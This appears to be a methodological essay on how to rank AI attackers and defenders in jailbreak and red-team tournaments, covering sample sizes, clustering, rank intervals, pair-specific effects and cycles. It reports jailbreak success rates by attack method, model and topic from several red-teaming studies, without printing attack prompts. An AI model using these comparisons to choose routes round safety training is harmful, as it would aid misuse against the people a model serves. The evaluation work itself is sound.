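Prompts make good items only if every defender receives the same ones. In a live round-robin, attackers write new prompts for each opponent, so they use most prompts against only one defender, and a prompt's difficulty can't be separated from that defender's strength. Replaying the prompts against every defender would solve this, but it would favour the defenders that the attackers hadn't practised on.

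### Can item response theory be trusted with so few models?

Exam boards usually calibrate their questions on large numbers of students, but an AI contest may have ten entrants, chosen because they are popular, affordable or new. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual methods work on such data. The study took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six AI benchmarks, simulated results under 18,000 conditions, and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when their abilities weren't normally distributed.

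More battles between the same entrants only partly solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking a fixed model the same question again can reduce noise but doesn't create a new test-taker. In their simulations, the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of test-takers, and the error in abilities with the square root of the number of items. A round-robin among n entrants has few of either, since each attacker faces at most n − 1 other defenders and each defender at most n − 1 other attackers.

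This criticism is much more serious for the 2PL than for the additive model. Seven accurate cells were enough in the four-model example because the additive formula was exactly right. If the formula is nearly right, a small pool with many battles per cell can still give useful ratings. But repeated battles can't average out a matchup's real departure from the formula, and in a pool of four, each attacker's rating depends on just three opponents.

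Several models from one family may share weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Takayama and Shimizu warn that this can make the standard errors misleading, because the usual calculation assumes that the test-takers are independent.

Putting results into one statistical model does not make them comparable either. Takayama and Shimizu combined two sources of MMLU results, one recording the probability a model gave to the correct answer and the other only whether its chosen answer was correct. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% chooses that answer, so it scores 0.6 in the first source and 1 in the second. For the 22 models that appeared in both, the second source tended to give higher ability estimates. Likewise, if matchups have different judges or round limits, the effects of those rules could appear in an additive fit as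 differences in strength.

Their method does help with one practical problem, which is that some papers publish success rates without the results of individual battles. It accepts any response between 0 and 1, so a rate of .25 can go directly into the fit. With W battles and Y wins in each cell, the computer minimises the sum over cells of

W × ln(1 + e^η) − Y × η,

where η is the predicted log-odds. For ordinary wins and losses, this gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood. If W is unknown, every cell has to count equally, and that can be costly. In the simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding noisy yes-or-no responses to more precise data at equal weight sometimes made the item estimates worse. Organisers should therefore publish the number of battles behind every rate.

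Whether one ability is enough also varies by subject. Takayama and Shimizu found that a single component accounted for 64% of the variation between items in high school psychology but only 21% in high school mathematics. Evaluators should check a cross-play matrix in the same way before relying on one attack and one defence rating per model. The most direct check is to leave out some cells, predict them from the fitted ratings, and compare the predictions with the actual results.

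## How many battles does a trustworthy ranking need?

Checking predicted cells against actual results is useful only if the actual results are accurate, and a success rate measured from five battles can easily be off by 13 percentage points. The number of battles needed depends on how close the models are and on whether the ranking must hold only for the contest's scenarios or also for similar ones.

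### Sampling error in a cell, row or column

If n independent battles each succeed with probability p, the observed success rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With enough battles, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 13.4 percentage points with 5 battles and 2.9 with 105.

A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is

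1/√(n p(1 − p)).

At a 10% win rate, the standard error of the log-odds is 1.49 with 5 battles per matchup and 0.33 with 105. An error of 0.33 means the 95% interval for the odds runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. With 5 battles the formula is hardly usable, because 59% of these matchups would contain no wins.

The two scales disagree about which cells are precise. These are the errors with 105 battles:

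| True success rate | Standard error of the rate | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points | 0.98 |
| 10% | 2.9 points | 0.33 |
| 50% | 4.9 points | 0.20 |

When successes are rare, the error in log-odds is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes. A cell with two successes therefore gives only a rough estimate of the odds, even after 200 battles.

Averaging k cells with similar success rates and equal numbers of battles divides the standard error by √k. At a 10% success rate, the average of three cells with 105 battles each has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the average of seventeen cells with 5 battles each has a standard error of 3.3 points. With 5 battles per cell, an eighteen-model contest can therefore produce fairly good row and column averages even though its individual cells are almost worthless. Claims about one pair need many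 more battles in that pair's cell.

### Telling 7.9% from 9.5%

In the three-model matrix from *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus 4.6 lost 25 of 315 battles as a defender and GPT-5.4 lost 30 of 315. Jain and colleagues compared the two with Fisher's exact test and got p = 0.573, so two equally good defenders could easily show a gap this large.

The number of battles that would reliably detect such a gap follows in four steps:

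1. The variance of a single battle is p(1 − p), which is .073 for Opus and .086 for GPT-5.4. With n battles per defender, the standard error of the gap is √(.159/n). At n = 315 this is 2.2 points, more than the gap of 1.6 points.
2. To keep false alarms to 5%, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors.
3. For the observed gap to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
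4. The standard error therefore has to be 1.59/2.80 = 0.57 points. Solving √(.159/n) = .0057 gives an n of about 5,000.

That is 16 times the 315 battles Jain and colleagues ran per defender, or about 80 per scenario and pair instead of 5. The number of battles needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so large gaps take far fewer battles to detect. With 315 battles per defender, the contest had an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 7.9% from one of about 15%.

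A gap of 1.6 points may not be worth resolving. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.8 points in GPT-5.4's favour to 6.0 in Opus's. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating in advance what difference a test can detect. If only gaps of 3 points or more matter, about 1,500 battles per defender are enough.

### Battles that share scenarios, ideas and judges

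The calculation above is too optimistic because it treats every battle as independent evidence. A scenario that suits one defender affects all of that defender's battles in it. Attack ideas also recur, and the replays by Jain and colleagues showed that an attack that has beaten a model once often beats it again. A judge that misreads one style of answer will misread it repeatedly.

A common correction is the design effect, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives as

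1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average number of results per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike results in the same group are. The required sample grows by this factor. With 15 battles per scenario and an ICC of .35, the design effect is 5.9, so 315 battles are worth about 53 independent ones.

Those figures are close to the real ones for Opus. It lost 9 of 15 battles on one scenario and 8 of 15 on another, while its other 8 losses came from five scenarios and it lost none on the remaining fourteen. The standard error of its 7.9% loss rate depends heavily on how the calculation treats this clustering:

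| What varies between repeats | Standard error | What the error describes |
|---|---|---|
| Battles within each scenario | 1.2 points | Rerunning the same 21 scenarios |
| All 315 battles, as one pool | 1.5 points | Neither question properly |
| Whole scenarios | 3.7 points | Using 21 new scenarios of the same kind |

The bootstrap, the resampling method that Yang and colleagues used to check the CodeClash ranking, can estimate these errors for any rating method. Resampling battles separately within each scenario shows how much the ratings vary by chance from battle to battle. To include the variation due to which scenarios the organisers chose, resample whole scenarios with all their battles. Each resample should use the same scenarios for every model, so that an unusually hard set affects them all.

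Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where 16 models attempted each of 99 coding problems five times under each of two prompts. Pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. For the same problems, the intervals were about twice as wide as they should be, because pooling counts stable differences in difficulty as luck. When the researchers resampled whole problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

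More battles on the same scenarios soon stop helping. For Opus, even an unlimited number would only reduce the error for new scenarios from 3.7 points to about 3.5. If the true gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 is 1.6 points, determining which is the better defender on scenarios of this kind would take more than 650 scenarios, with 15 battles per defender on each.

New scenarios cost more than new battles, so the cheapest design needs some of both. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per problem as

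√((W/B) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run)),

where W is the average variance between runs of one problem and B is the variance in success rates between problems. For Opus, W/B is about 1.9. If a new scenario costs as much as 100 battles, the best number is therefore about 14 battles per scenario, close to the 15 that Jain and colleagues ran.

Resampling scenarios also has limits. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of AI defenders against social engineering, resampled its 20 families of scenarios and cautions that the resulting intervals describe variation among the families built for the study, not performance in deployment. Resampling a small set can also give unstable results. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), resampling 20 items raised the p-value for a rare outcome from .025 to .18, partly because some resamples contained almost no cases of it.

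### Intervals for ranks

The same resampling gives an interval for each model's rank. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that 173 systems attempted. They drew 268 tasks at a time, because resampling all 500 can be unreliable when systems are nearly tied. Each of the two joint leaders came first in about 30% of resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26%. Both leaders had 80% intervals from rank 1 to rank 6, and thirteen systems belonged in the top tier.

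The leader's score is also probably too high, because luck helps decide who leads. Xu and colleagues estimate that the top score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record in 2025 were smaller than that. A defender's worst-case score has the same bias.

Another method starts from intervals for the difference between each pair of models. If *a* rivals are clearly better than a model and *b* are clearly worse, its rank among *n* models lies between *a* + 1 and *n* − *b*, as *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains. In a pool of eighteen, a model with three clearly better rivals and ten clearly worse ones ranks between 4th and 8th. The intervals must be wide enough to hold for all pairs at once. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, so separate tests at the 5% level would find seven or eight false differences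 on average even if all the models were equal.

Models whose rank intervals overlap should share a place unless a direct comparison separates them. Listing them as 1st, 2nd and 3rd suggests an order that a rerun could easily reverse. Tied models may still differ, but the data can't separate them. Two particular models should be compared using the interval for the difference between their loss rates. If one defender lost 25 of 315 battles and another lost 42, their separate 95% intervals would overlap (4.9–10.9% and 9.6–17.1%), but the interval for the difference, from 0.6 to 10.2 points, would exclude zero.

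The resulting ties can be very large. On an October 2026 math leaderboard from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the top model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of results whose removal would change a leaderboard. On an older set of 57,477 votes from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

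Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the ranking. Upsets have the most influence, as they do on Elo ratings.

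Losing data at random does much less harm. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. A tiny lead always depends on a few results, and a tie would have described the top two better. But even when the ranking used confidence intervals to allow ties, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. MT-bench, which has expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was sturdier. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes.

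In the three-model matrix, removing six of GPT-5.4's losses would put it ahead of Opus. Before publishing, organisers can check how few battles they would have to remove to change the top places, and read the transcripts of the battles that decide them, where a judge's error or a software crash would matter most.

### Does the ranking repeat?

A more direct test is to run the tournament twice and correlate the two sets of ratings. If that costs too much, organisers can split the existing battles into random halves and compare those. Each half is noisier than the full data, so the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts the correlation r between halves to

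2r/(1 + r).

For example, a correlation of .73 becomes .84. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

Henniger and Poesia ran their eighteen-model puzzle tournament three times. The rankings correlated at .95 with one another, which implies a reliability of .98 for the three tournaments combined. They conclude that one tournament would have been enough to recover the ranking, although only 61% of the pairings had the same result all three times.

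A high correlation is easier to get when the models differ greatly in strength, and the models tested ranged from 135 to 1746 Elo points. A high correlation is also weak evidence that closely rated models are in the right order. The same three models filled the top three places in only 61% of the bootstrap resamples.

Comparing rankings from random halves of each scenario's battles tests whether the ranking depends on chance in individual battles. Putting different scenarios in each half tests whether it depends on the choice of scenarios. Neither comparison detects a judge that is consistently biased against one model.

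### Which cells to play when there are too many

A pool of eighteen models has 306 cells, and organisers may not be able to run every matchup. The additive model can estimate the missing cells, but only if the schedule connects all the attackers and defenders. Two attackers are directly comparable if they have faced the same defender, and indirectly comparable through a chain of such links.

Attackers' strengths can be compared only if matchups link them through shared defenders. Suppose P attacks Q, Q attacks R, R attacks S and S attacks P. These matchups would connect four chess players, but here no two attackers have faced the same defender, so their strengths can't be compared. Connecting n models in both roles takes at least 2n − 1 attacker-defender pairings, which is 7 for four models and 35 for eighteen.

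A minimal schedule is risky because errors accumulate along a chain of comparisons. If each cell's log-odds have a standard error of 0.33, a comparison of two attackers through one shared defender has a standard error of 0.46, and a comparison through a chain with two shared defenders has a standard error of 0.65. One odd matchup can also distort every comparison that passes through it, so each attacker and defender should face several opponents.

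A battle gives the most information about the models' strengths when they are evenly matched. If p is the attacker's chance of success, the information a battle gives about the log-odds is p(1 − p), so 38 battles at a 50% success rate are as informative as 105 at 10% or about 950 at 1%. To tell two strong defenders apart, organisers should therefore use the strongest attackers available, and the same ones against both.

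Choosing battles this way makes plain averages misleading. In the four-model example, Q breaks S half the time and P breaks R half the time. If S and R defended only in those battles, both would lose 50% of the time, even though S's defence factor is three times R's.

Stopping rules can bias averages even when all the opponents are equally strong. Suppose a scheduler drops any defender that loses its first battle and gives the others one more. Defenders with a true loss rate of 10% will then have an average observed rate of 14.5%, because those that lose their first battle don't get another that could lower their rate.

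Fitting attack and defence strengths corrects for unequal opponents if the formula is right. If it is only roughly right, the pairs that play most often have the most influence on the ratings. Sargent and colleagues point out that two schedules can then produce different rankings of the same models, even with unlimited data. Their remedy includes weighting each result by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a battle with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. This requires organisers to record those probabilities and give every pair some chance of playing. Very small probabilities create very large weights, which make the ratings noisy, so organisers should choose some of the pairs at random.

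## Do some attackers do unusually well against particular defenders?

Attack and defence ratings correct for unequal opponents only if overall strength explains the results. It doesn't if one attacker happens to be good at exploiting one defender's weakness. The full model therefore adds a term for each pair:

logit p_ij = μ + α_i − δ_j + γ_ij.

The pair-specific effect, γ_ij, is the difference between a cell's log-odds and the value that the two models' overall strengths predict. A γ of 0.69 doubles the attacker's odds. If these effects are large, an attacker's rank depends on which defenders are in the pool, and its rating is a poor guide to how it will do against any one of them.

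### A test with four cells

The simplest test uses two attackers, i and j, and two defenders, k and l. It compares i's advantage over j against one defender with its advantage against the other:

odds ratio = (odds_ik × odds_jl) / (odds_il × odds_jk).

All the attack and defence strengths cancel, so the odds ratio is 1 whenever strengths are additive. In the four-model example, P and Q attack R and S with these success rates (odds in brackets):

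| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| P | .50 (1) | .25 (1/3) |
| Q | .75 (3) | .50 (1) |

Q has three times P's odds against both defenders, so the odds ratio is 1. If Q instead broke S 90% of the time, its odds against S would be 9, or 27 times P's. Its odds against R would still be three times P's, so the odds ratio would be 27/3 = 9.

These four cells alone can't show which of them is unusual. Q might be especially good against S, P might be especially bad against S, or either attacker's results against R might be unusual. The pool contains six such sets of four cells without self-matchups. The two that include Q's attacks on S both give 9, and the other four give 1, which suggests that Q's result against S is the unusual one.

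Observed odds ratios are noisy because they combine the errors of four cells. With 105 battles per cell and success rates near 10%, the ratio has to reach about 3.6 before its 95% interval excludes 1. Searching for the largest ratio is also risky because eighteen models form 18,360 such sets of four cells, and about 900 of them would look significant at the 5% level even if strengths were additive.

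The estimated effect for a single pair can be very uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 24 times when attacking itself, while the additive fit predicted about 11 wins. Its odds of winning were about 2.4 times the predicted odds, but that prediction relies partly on a matchup with only three wins. Allowing for that, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 6.5, so luck may explain the gap.

### What eight games per cell can't show

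The problem is worse in larger tables with fewer battles per cell. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the hidden-role game Among Us inside Minecraft, with two impostors against six crewmates. Twelve models each played impostor against all twelve as crewmates, including themselves, with two games for each of four combinations of harness settings. That makes 1,152 games, but only eight per cell.

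With two games, a cell's success rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if every matchup were balanced, half the cells would show 0% or 100%. Pooling all eight games gives a standard error of 18 percentage points at a 50% success rate. An odds ratio calculated from four of these eight-game cells would have to reach about 16 to stand out from chance.

Qwen3.6-27B seems to do unusually well against Gemini 3 Flash, one of the hardest crewmates to beat. It was an average impostor overall but won four of their eight games, while all the other impostors together won 13 of 88 (15%) against the same crewmate. An impostor with a true success rate of 15% would win at least four of eight games about 2% of the time. Because the table has 144 cells, a few results this surprising are likely by luck alone. Playing new games in that cell and in the cells used for comparison would test whether the advantage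 is real.

Pooling the four harness combinations also hides a much larger effect. The crewmates used two harnesses. One tracked beliefs about each player and planned a step at a time, while the other kept a record of recent events and followed a longer plan. The matchup tables give these totals for two of the crewmates:

| Crewmate | Losses with belief tracking | Losses with longer plans | All losses |
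|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 47 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 63 of 96 |
| Gemma4-31B | 13 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 54 of 96 |

Both crewmates faced the same impostors, so neither had easier opponents. GPT-5-mini did far worse than Gemma4-31B in one harness and far better in the other, though their pooled totals are fairly close. Chance can't plausibly explain a reversal this large over 48 games per harness.

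Grouping cells also makes it possible to test whether models are generally better at fooling their own copies, which single cells can't show. Across all twelve models, impostors won 46 of 96 games against copies of themselves (48%) and 581 of 1,056 against other models (55%). The gap is within the range of chance, and there is no sign of an advantage against copies.

### Separating pair effects from luck

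Psychologists had the same problem with data on people. If one member of a group likes another, the first may like everyone, the second may be popular, or the two may get on particularly well. Warner, Kenny and Stoto published a method for such data in 1979 that became the social relations model. Warner (1980), in *Round robin analysis of variance*, gives as typical uses the attraction ratings members of a small group give one another and the share of each two-person conversation that each person spends speaking. Ordinary analysis of variance had to be modified because the tables have empty cells.

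The social relations model divides the variation in a table into four parts. Each has an equivalent in a cross-play matrix:

| Part | In data on people | In a cross-play matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Some people like others more | Spread of attack strengths, α |
| Partner | Some people are more popular | Spread of defence strengths, δ |
| Relationship | Some pairs get on unusually well | Spread of pair-specific effects, γ |
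| Error | Ratings vary from one occasion to the next | Luck in individual battles |

The social relations model treats people as random draws from a population. Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that the focus is therefore on how much the effects vary, not on any particular person's effect. This suits the question of how much pairings matter in general, but it suits a leaderboard less well because readers want to know about particular models and organisers rarely choose entrants at random.

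In a worked example on who seeks advice from whom, *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) first accounts for friendships and the organisational chart. Of the remaining variation, actors explain about 23%, partners about 43%, and particular pairs and error combined about a third.

Separating pair effects from luck requires repeated battles in each cell, because a single unexpected win could come from either. With repeated battles, we can estimate how much variation to expect from luck alone. Suppose the log-odds in each cell rest on 105 battles at a 10% success rate, which gives a standard error of 0.33, and their differences from the additive predictions have a standard deviation of 0.50. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the total gives 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14, so the pair effects have a standard deviation of about 0.38. With five battles per cell, the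 standard error would be about 1.5, much larger than the pair effects.

Pair effects account for 0.14 of the total variance of 0.25, or a little under 60%. If a cell's log-odds are 1.0 above the prediction, the best estimate of the pair effect γ is therefore a little under 0.6, and the rest is probably luck.

Repeated battles between an attacker and a defender should cover many scenarios. If they all use the same few, the results can't show whether the attacker is generally good against that defender or only does well in those scenarios.

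The social relations model also estimates the correlation between γ_ij and γ_ji, which measures whether pair effects are mutual. In the advice example this correlation was .64, so when someone was unusually likely to seek a particular colleague's advice, that colleague also tended to seek theirs. In a cross-play matrix, a positive correlation would mean that pairs of models tend to be unusually good, or unusually bad, at breaking each other, while a negative one would mean that the advantage tends to go one way. In two-way duels the pair effects enter as γ_ij − γ_ji, so equal effects cancel, while one-sided effects favour one model and can create cycles.

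*Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) adapts the model to counts, such as wins out of a number of battles. It also lets the strength of mutuality depend on another variable, which in an AI contest could be whether two models come from the same lab. But this version can only produce a positive correlation, so it would miss one-sided advantages. According to the paper, a different formula would allow a negative one.

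### Describing pair effects with fewer numbers

A table of eighteen models has 271 spare cells after the additive fit, so giving every pair its own γ would require 271 extra numbers. Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, reviews a more economical approach that combines the social relations model with multiplicative terms. Each attacker gets a short list of traits, u_i, each defender gets a matching list, v_j, and the pair effect is

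γ_ij = u_i · v_j,

which means multiplying the matching traits and adding the results.

With a single trait, u might measure how much an attacker relies on persuasion, and v how much more easily a defender yields to persuasion than to other methods. This trait would double the odds of success for an attacker with u = 1 against a defender with v = 0.7, and halve them against one with v = −0.7. The fitted traits have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

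Giving each model one trait per role adds 33 free parameters for eighteen models, instead of 271. In a pool of four it adds five, which uses up all five spare cells and leaves no data to test the formula. Statistical models of this kind are therefore useful mainly in larger pools.

Chen and Joachims proposed the related blade-chest model in 2016 for contests in which both players have the same job. Each player has a "blade" vector for attacking and a "chest" vector for defending, and in one version the log-odds that i beats j are

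blade_i · chest_j − blade_j · chest_i.

If γ_ij equals blade_i · chest_j, it is exactly the pair effect left over in a two-way duel. The vectors can be hard to fit because the likelihood may have several peaks, so different starting values can give different answers. Testing the model on held-out cells shows whether the extra traits improve its predictions.

### Do models from the same lab have an advantage?

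Models from the same lab may share training data and habits, which could help them resist one another's attacks. Henniger and Poesia tested a version of this idea in their puzzle duels by checking whether solvers did better on puzzles written by models from their own lab. They fitted a logistic regression with a separate strength for each proposer and each solver, plus one term for same-lab pairs, which is the additive model with a single γ shared by all those pairs.

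The odds ratio for the same-lab term was 1.03, equivalent to half a percentage point. Henniger and Poesia tested whether this could be chance by shuffling the lab labels among the models, and got p = 0.87. The analysis needed to include the separate strengths because a lab whose models are all strong solvers would otherwise seem to have an advantage on its own puzzles.

The result covers some labs much better than others. Of the 306 ordered pairs, 46 match two models from the same lab, and 40 of those are from OpenAI or Anthropic. An average near zero could also result from an advantage in one lab cancelling out a disadvantage in another. Puzzles also don't test safety training, and sharing that probably matters more in a jailbreak contest.

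A second result suggests that pair effects of any kind were modest in these duels. Three additional solvers attempted all the puzzles, and each solver's failure rates put the eighteen proposers in a similar order to the original duels, with correlations from .87 to .98. If success had depended heavily on the pairing, the rankings should have varied more from solver to solver.

### What if two models trained against each other?

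Training an attacker and a defender together could link them more strongly than coming from the same lab. The attacker might learn the defender's particular weaknesses, or the defender might learn to stop the attacker's particular attacks.

The two kinds of safety training that La Malfa and colleagues compared both work this way: Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, and Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play uses separate add-on weights. The researchers pitted each method's attackers against the other's defenders, and both against the original Qwen model. The table shows success rates over 100 harmful requests, with the 3-billion-parameter models first and the 7-billion-parameter models second:

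| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | Original Qwen | Self-RedTeam | Anchored Bipolicy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18%, 9% | – | 6%, 6% |
| Anchored Bipolicy | 35%, 24% | 17%, 18% | – |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is markedly more permissive. But the Anchored Bipolicy attackers also did better against the original model, so stronger attacking could explain most of the gap. For the smaller models, the Anchored Bipolicy attacker's odds of success were 2.5 times the Self-RedTeam attacker's against the original model, and 3.2 times when each attacked the other's defender. If strengths are additive, the Anchored Bipolicy defender's defence factor is about 1.3 times the Self-RedTeam defender's for the smaller models and 1.1 times for the larger ones. With 100 requests per cell, chance could easily produce either difference.

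A pair effect would show up in the two blank cells, where each attacker faces the defender it trained with. For the smaller models, additive strengths predict success rates of about 8% for Self-RedTeam and 14% for Anchored Bipolicy, compared with 6% and 17% for the larger models. Rates well above these would suggest that attackers learn to exploit their training partners, while rates well below them would suggest that defenders learn to stop those attackers.

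La Malfa and colleagues explain the weaker Self-RedTeam attackers differently. When both roles share weights, an update that improves the defence also changes the attacker, so the two goals interfere. This interference would lower α against every defender and wouldn't require any pair effect. The explanation fits the poor results against the original model. The smaller attacker also failed in very basic ways, sometimes writing advice on improving an attack instead of the attack itself.

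### Do attackers specialise in the model they practised on?

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers against GPT-4.1 and tested them on three other models. Their best multi-turn attacker succeeded on 90.0% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1 and 88.3% to 92.5% against the others. On HarmBench, a different set of requests, it succeeded on 91.0% against GPT-4.1 and 82.0% to 88.5% against the others. Most of its skill therefore carried over, although these results could hide an advantage against GPT-4.1 if the other models are easier to break.

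Comparing it with a second attacker, SEMA, removes differences in defence strength. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both attackers, which started from the same base model, with these results against two of the new defenders:

| Requests | Defender | GPT-4.1-trained attacker | SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| AdvBench | Gemma-2-9B | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% | 79.5% |
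| HarmBench | Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 75.5% |

On AdvBench, which attacker does better depends on the defender, with an odds ratio of about 4.8. On HarmBench the odds ratio is 1.0, with no sign of specialisation. The percentages imply that the AdvBench test had about 120 requests, so the 95% interval for its odds ratio is about 1.1 to 21. The apparent specialisation on AdvBench may be luck, or it may exist only for that set of requests.

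Live attackers can adapt to a new defender, which may be why their skill transfers so well. The recorded attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* transferred much worse.

### Some methods work much better on some defenders

The clearest pair effects come from a comparison of attack methods. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Two of the methods covered all three defenders in full:

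| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% (667) | 5.02% (393) | 8.75% (685) |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% (235) | 0.42% (33) | 7.63% (597) |

The cleanest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because the same attacker model ran both methods against both defenders. The odds of breaking Opus 4.8 were 1.8 times the odds of breaking Fable 5 when the attacker used tree search, and 7.3 times when it used persuasion. The second ratio is 4.1 times the first, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 6.1 if the attempts are independent.

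Static obfuscation, another method that doesn't adapt to the defender's replies, also separated the two models more than tree search did. In 46,956 attempts against each model, it succeeded 80 times against Opus and 17 times against Fable 5. This may be because an adaptive method can adjust to whatever weakness a defender has, while a fixed method works only if it matches one.

Differences in how often the models answered don't explain the persuasion result. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of tree-search attempts and Opus answered 91.0%. Among the requests each model answered, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus. Persuasion still succeeded far less often against Fable 5, at 0.7% compared with 3.1%.

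Fable 5.1 looks even more unusual, because persuasion worked almost as well against it as tree search did. But Franco tested it months later with a newer attacker model, so the contrast between the two Fable models may come partly from the attacker. This would happen if the new attacker had improved more at persuasion than at tree search, because only an equal improvement in log-odds cancels out of the odds ratio. Franco also changed the model that scored responses during tree search, which could have affected the tree search results.

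The rows of this table are methods, but a cross-play matrix would show the same pattern if its attacker models favoured different methods. A model that relied on one-shot persuasion would look weak against Fable 5 and much stronger against Opus. Success also varies by topic. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, about six times its average across all topics. A pair effect measured on one mix of scenarios may therefore be much larger or smaller on another.

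## What if the results form a cycle?

Suppose X beats Y in two-way duels, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, as in rock-paper-scissors. No ranking can then place the winner of every duel above the loser. Only some pair-specific effects can cause such a cycle, and noisy results often contain cycles that are due only to luck.

### Crossings and cycles

People use the word "non-transitivity" for two different problems. One is a crossing, where one attacker does better than another against one defender but worse against a second, which casts doubt on the ranking of attackers. Jain and colleagues' three-model matrix contains a crossing. Opus 4.6 won more battles than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the defender was Opus (15 to 7) or GPT-5.4 (16 to 7), but fewer when the defender was Gemini (22 to 24). A gap of two wins in 105 battles could easily be chance.

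A cycle affects the overall ranking. The winner between two models is the one that breaks the other more often over many duels, so finding a cycle requires comparing each cell with its mirror image across the diagonal.

A matrix can have a cycle without any crossings:

| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | .65 | .60 | .40 |
| Y | .50 | .40 | .35 |
| Z | .45 | .30 | .25 |

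X is the best attacker against every defender, followed by Y and then Z. The defence ranking is the reverse against every attacker, with Z best and X worst. But in duels, X beats Y (.60 to .50), Y beats Z (.35 to .30), and Z beats X (.45 to .40). No overall ranking agrees with all three duels, even though the attack and defence rankings are both clear.

Statisticians distinguish several levels of transitivity. Let q_ij be the probability that i wins a duel against j, ignoring draws, and suppose that q_XY and q_YZ are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines it, requires q_XZ to be at least one half too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires q_XZ to be at least as large as both q_XY and q_YZ. Linear stochastic transitivity requires every q_ij to be the same increasing function of the difference between two ratings, as in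 the Bradley-Terry model. Each level implies the one before it.

A cycle violates even the weak level. If X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 90% of the time and X beats Z 70% of the time, the results satisfy the weak level but not the strong one. X is clearly the best of the three, although Y beats Z more often than X does. A crossing between two attackers needn't violate any of these levels, because they describe duels, where the crossing may cancel out.

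### Why additive strengths rule out cycles

The margin m_ij is the log-odds that i wins a duel against j. With additive strengths, the margin is s_i − s_j, where s is a model's attack strength plus its defence strength. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then s_X > s_Y > s_Z, so X must also beat Z. This is true however much a model's attack and defence strengths differ, so Q, a joint-best attacker and the worst defender in the four-model example, can't cause a cycle there.

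The margins around any loop also add up to zero:

m_XY + m_YZ + m_ZX = (s_X − s_Y) + (s_Y − s_Z) + (s_Z − s_X) = 0.

In a cycle all three margins are positive, so their sum can't be zero.

Pair-specific effects change the margin to

m_ij = s_i − s_j + (γ_ij − γ_ji).

Mutual effects cancel, so even very large ones don't change the duel ranking. Only one-sided effects can contribute to a cycle. An eighteen-model table has enough spare cells to estimate 136 independent one-sided effects and 135 mutual ones.

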